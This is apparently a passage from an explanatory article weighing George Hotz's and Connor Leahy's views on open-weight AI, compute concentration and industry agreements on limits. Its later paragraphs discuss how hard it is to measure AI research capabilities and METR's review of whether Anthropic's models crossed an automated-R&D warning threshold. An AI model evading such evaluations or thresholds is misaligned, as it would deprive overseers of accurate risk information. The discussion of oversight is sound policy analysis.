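This is good evidence for Hotz. The forum user worried that private improvements would leave public models far behind. That has not happened for the models companies sell, though Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The four-month lag will also matter more if progress speeds up, because models will improve more in that time.

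Hardware is much less evenly spread. Hotz told Leahy that no organisation should have 51% of the world's compute, and that the limit might even be 20%. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google, the largest owner, probably had a little over a fifth, which is close to Hotz's 20% limit and far below 51%.

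Owning chips is also different from using them to build the most powerful AI. Epoch AI points out that Google divides its compute among its AI laboratory, its other services and its cloud customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, which is 8% of Cuofano's total. Hotz was especially worried about a single training run taking a large share of the world's compute. The largest known run, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations. All the AI chips in the world at the end of 2025 could have performed that many in under seven hours at full speed.

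Hotz's cap would therefore change little today. In principle, it would still let five companies own all the world's compute, at 20% each. Downloading a model also does not give anyone the hardware to run it. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Even at half a byte each, they fill 550 gigabytes, far more memory than a tinybox has available for them.

The short lag also leaves little time to prepare for misuse. If a closed model proves useful to attackers, people will probably be able to download a comparable one about four months later, and its makers cannot withdraw it once it has been downloaded. Defenders would have it too, as Hotz hoped, but that helps only if defence can keep up with attack.

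### Agreement on limits

Hotz thought only a tyranny could stop everyone from building a dangerous machine, while Leahy thought people could design institutions that gave them reasons to cooperate.

Some of the people who stand to gain the most from building AI now say they want limits. In September 2026, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei joined other industry leaders in calling for slower development and stronger safety measures, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

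The companies would first have to agree on what to limit. A limit on what models can do is hard to enforce if, as Kinniment and colleagues found, the capabilities that help with AI research are getting harder to measure. Lorica raises a related question for regulators about what counts as AI improving itself. A cap on training compute, which Leahy wanted, is simpler because inspectors can count operations during training without having to judge what the finished model can do.

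Hotz could accept an agreement among a few laboratories, since he thought people could coordinate in groups within Dunbar's number, about 150, and the leading AI companies have far fewer heads than that. But the agreement would not bind companies outside it. If the American companies stopped at some limit and Moonshot did not, an open-weight model might pass the limit about three months later, judging by the present lag. It could take longer if Moonshot depends on the leaders' work to keep up.

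The companies would also need to trust one another's figures, and METR's work at Anthropic shows some of the difficulty. Anthropic let outsiders examine private data for weeks, which is real cooperation without coercion, but it kept the right to redact what they published. The two also disagreed about whether Anthropic's July models had crossed an early-warning threshold that the company had set for itself. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. If a company and a friendly reviewer can disagree about that, rival companies will need clearer rules and probably an inspector with legal powers.

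Inspecting a few companies falls far short of surveilling every kitchen, which would justify Hotz's talk of tyranny. But he also feared a government that decides who may have powerful AI, and inspectors who can block releases could give it that role, particularly if they covered open-weight models. The US government has held back so far, and Mozilla reports that officials debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against one. Delay may be a bigger problem for Leahy's side, because at the present rate the world's AI compute more than triples each year while governments negotiate.
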